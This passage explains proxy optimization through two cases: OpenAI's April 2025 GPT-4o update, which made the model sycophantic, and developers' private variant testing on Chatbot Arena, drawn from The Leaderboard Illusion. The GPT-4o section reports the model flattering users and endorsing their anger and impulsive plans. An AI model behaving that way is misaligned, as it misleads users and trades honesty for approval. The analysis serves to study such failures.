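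They prove that two such models settle on a single stable outcome if both use enough real data. That outcome isn't necessarily good, but they also show that alignment can differ from its level with real data alone by at most an amount proportional to the share of synthetic data.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Developers also use human judgments and automated measures to choose between finished models. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update a few days later, on April 28.

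OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* says that the company focused too much on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* describes the decision in more detail. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

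Before OpenAI released the update, the automated evaluations looked good. In an A/B test, which gives different versions to different groups of users, the people who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI's release checks did not include a specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

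OpenAI's staff made the final choice, but they based it on users' short-term approval. That approval was a poor held-out check because the model had already trained on a closely related signal. Users who give a thumbs-up to flattery will probably also favour a flattering model in an A/B test. The expert testers' judgement was more independent of the training, but it was vague.

OpenAI said afterwards that it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests looked good. How much weight testers' unease deserves depends on how often they raise false alarms. Suppose 5% of updates are bad, and testers feel uneasy about 80% of the bad ones and 20% of the good ones. Then only about 17% of the updates that make them uneasy are bad, and blocking all of those updates would stop nearly five good ones for each bad one. A better response would be to delay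 the release and test for the specific problem they suspect.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A version of the Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into scores. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some developers could test many variants privately and publish only the score they preferred. The researchers identified 27 private variants from Meta in the month before it released Llama 4, and ten from Google between January and March 2025. Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

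Publishing the best of many scores is a form of best-of-n over whole models, with users' votes as the proxy, so it is subject to the optimizer's curse. To separate luck from real differences in quality, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

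The identical copies' scores were uncertain by about 21 points either way. If that is a 95% interval, the standard error is about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical copies would score about 21 points too high on average. From their own simulations, Singh and colleagues report a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place but only about 50 points from 20 variants in another.

The Arena's organizers disputed these findings, replying that private testing was open to all developers and that a developer who submitted more variants wasn't treating others unfairly. They also objected that the simulations counted real differences in quality as distortion, since testing several variants and releasing the one people like best gives people a better model. Finally, they argued that any boost from luck is small and fades as new votes arrive after release.

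The last point is right if the published model keeps collecting votes. If three quarters of its votes come after release, an overestimate of 21 points shrinks to about five. The second point is right about variants that really differ, but a developer who can test only one variant is still less likely to find a good one than one who can test several.

Private testing can also help developers adapt to the Arena's users. When Singh and colleagues submitted three variants instead of one, the share of the Arena's prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. In a separate experiment, they increased the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on a test made from similar prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Meta advertised the Arena score of an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick that was tuned for conversation and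 differed from the model people could download.

On the Arena, users' votes determined each variant's score, and developers then chose which scores the public saw. Singh and colleagues couldn't see the private scores, so they don't know whether Meta published its highest-scoring variant. They recommended publishing every score and limiting each developer to a fixed number of private variants, such as three at a time. The organizers rejected publishing scores for models that nobody could use yet, though they were open to changing how often each model appears. If a developer tested three identical copies instead of 27, the expected boost from luck would fall from about 21 points to nine. Scoring the released model only on votes cast after its release would remove that boost.
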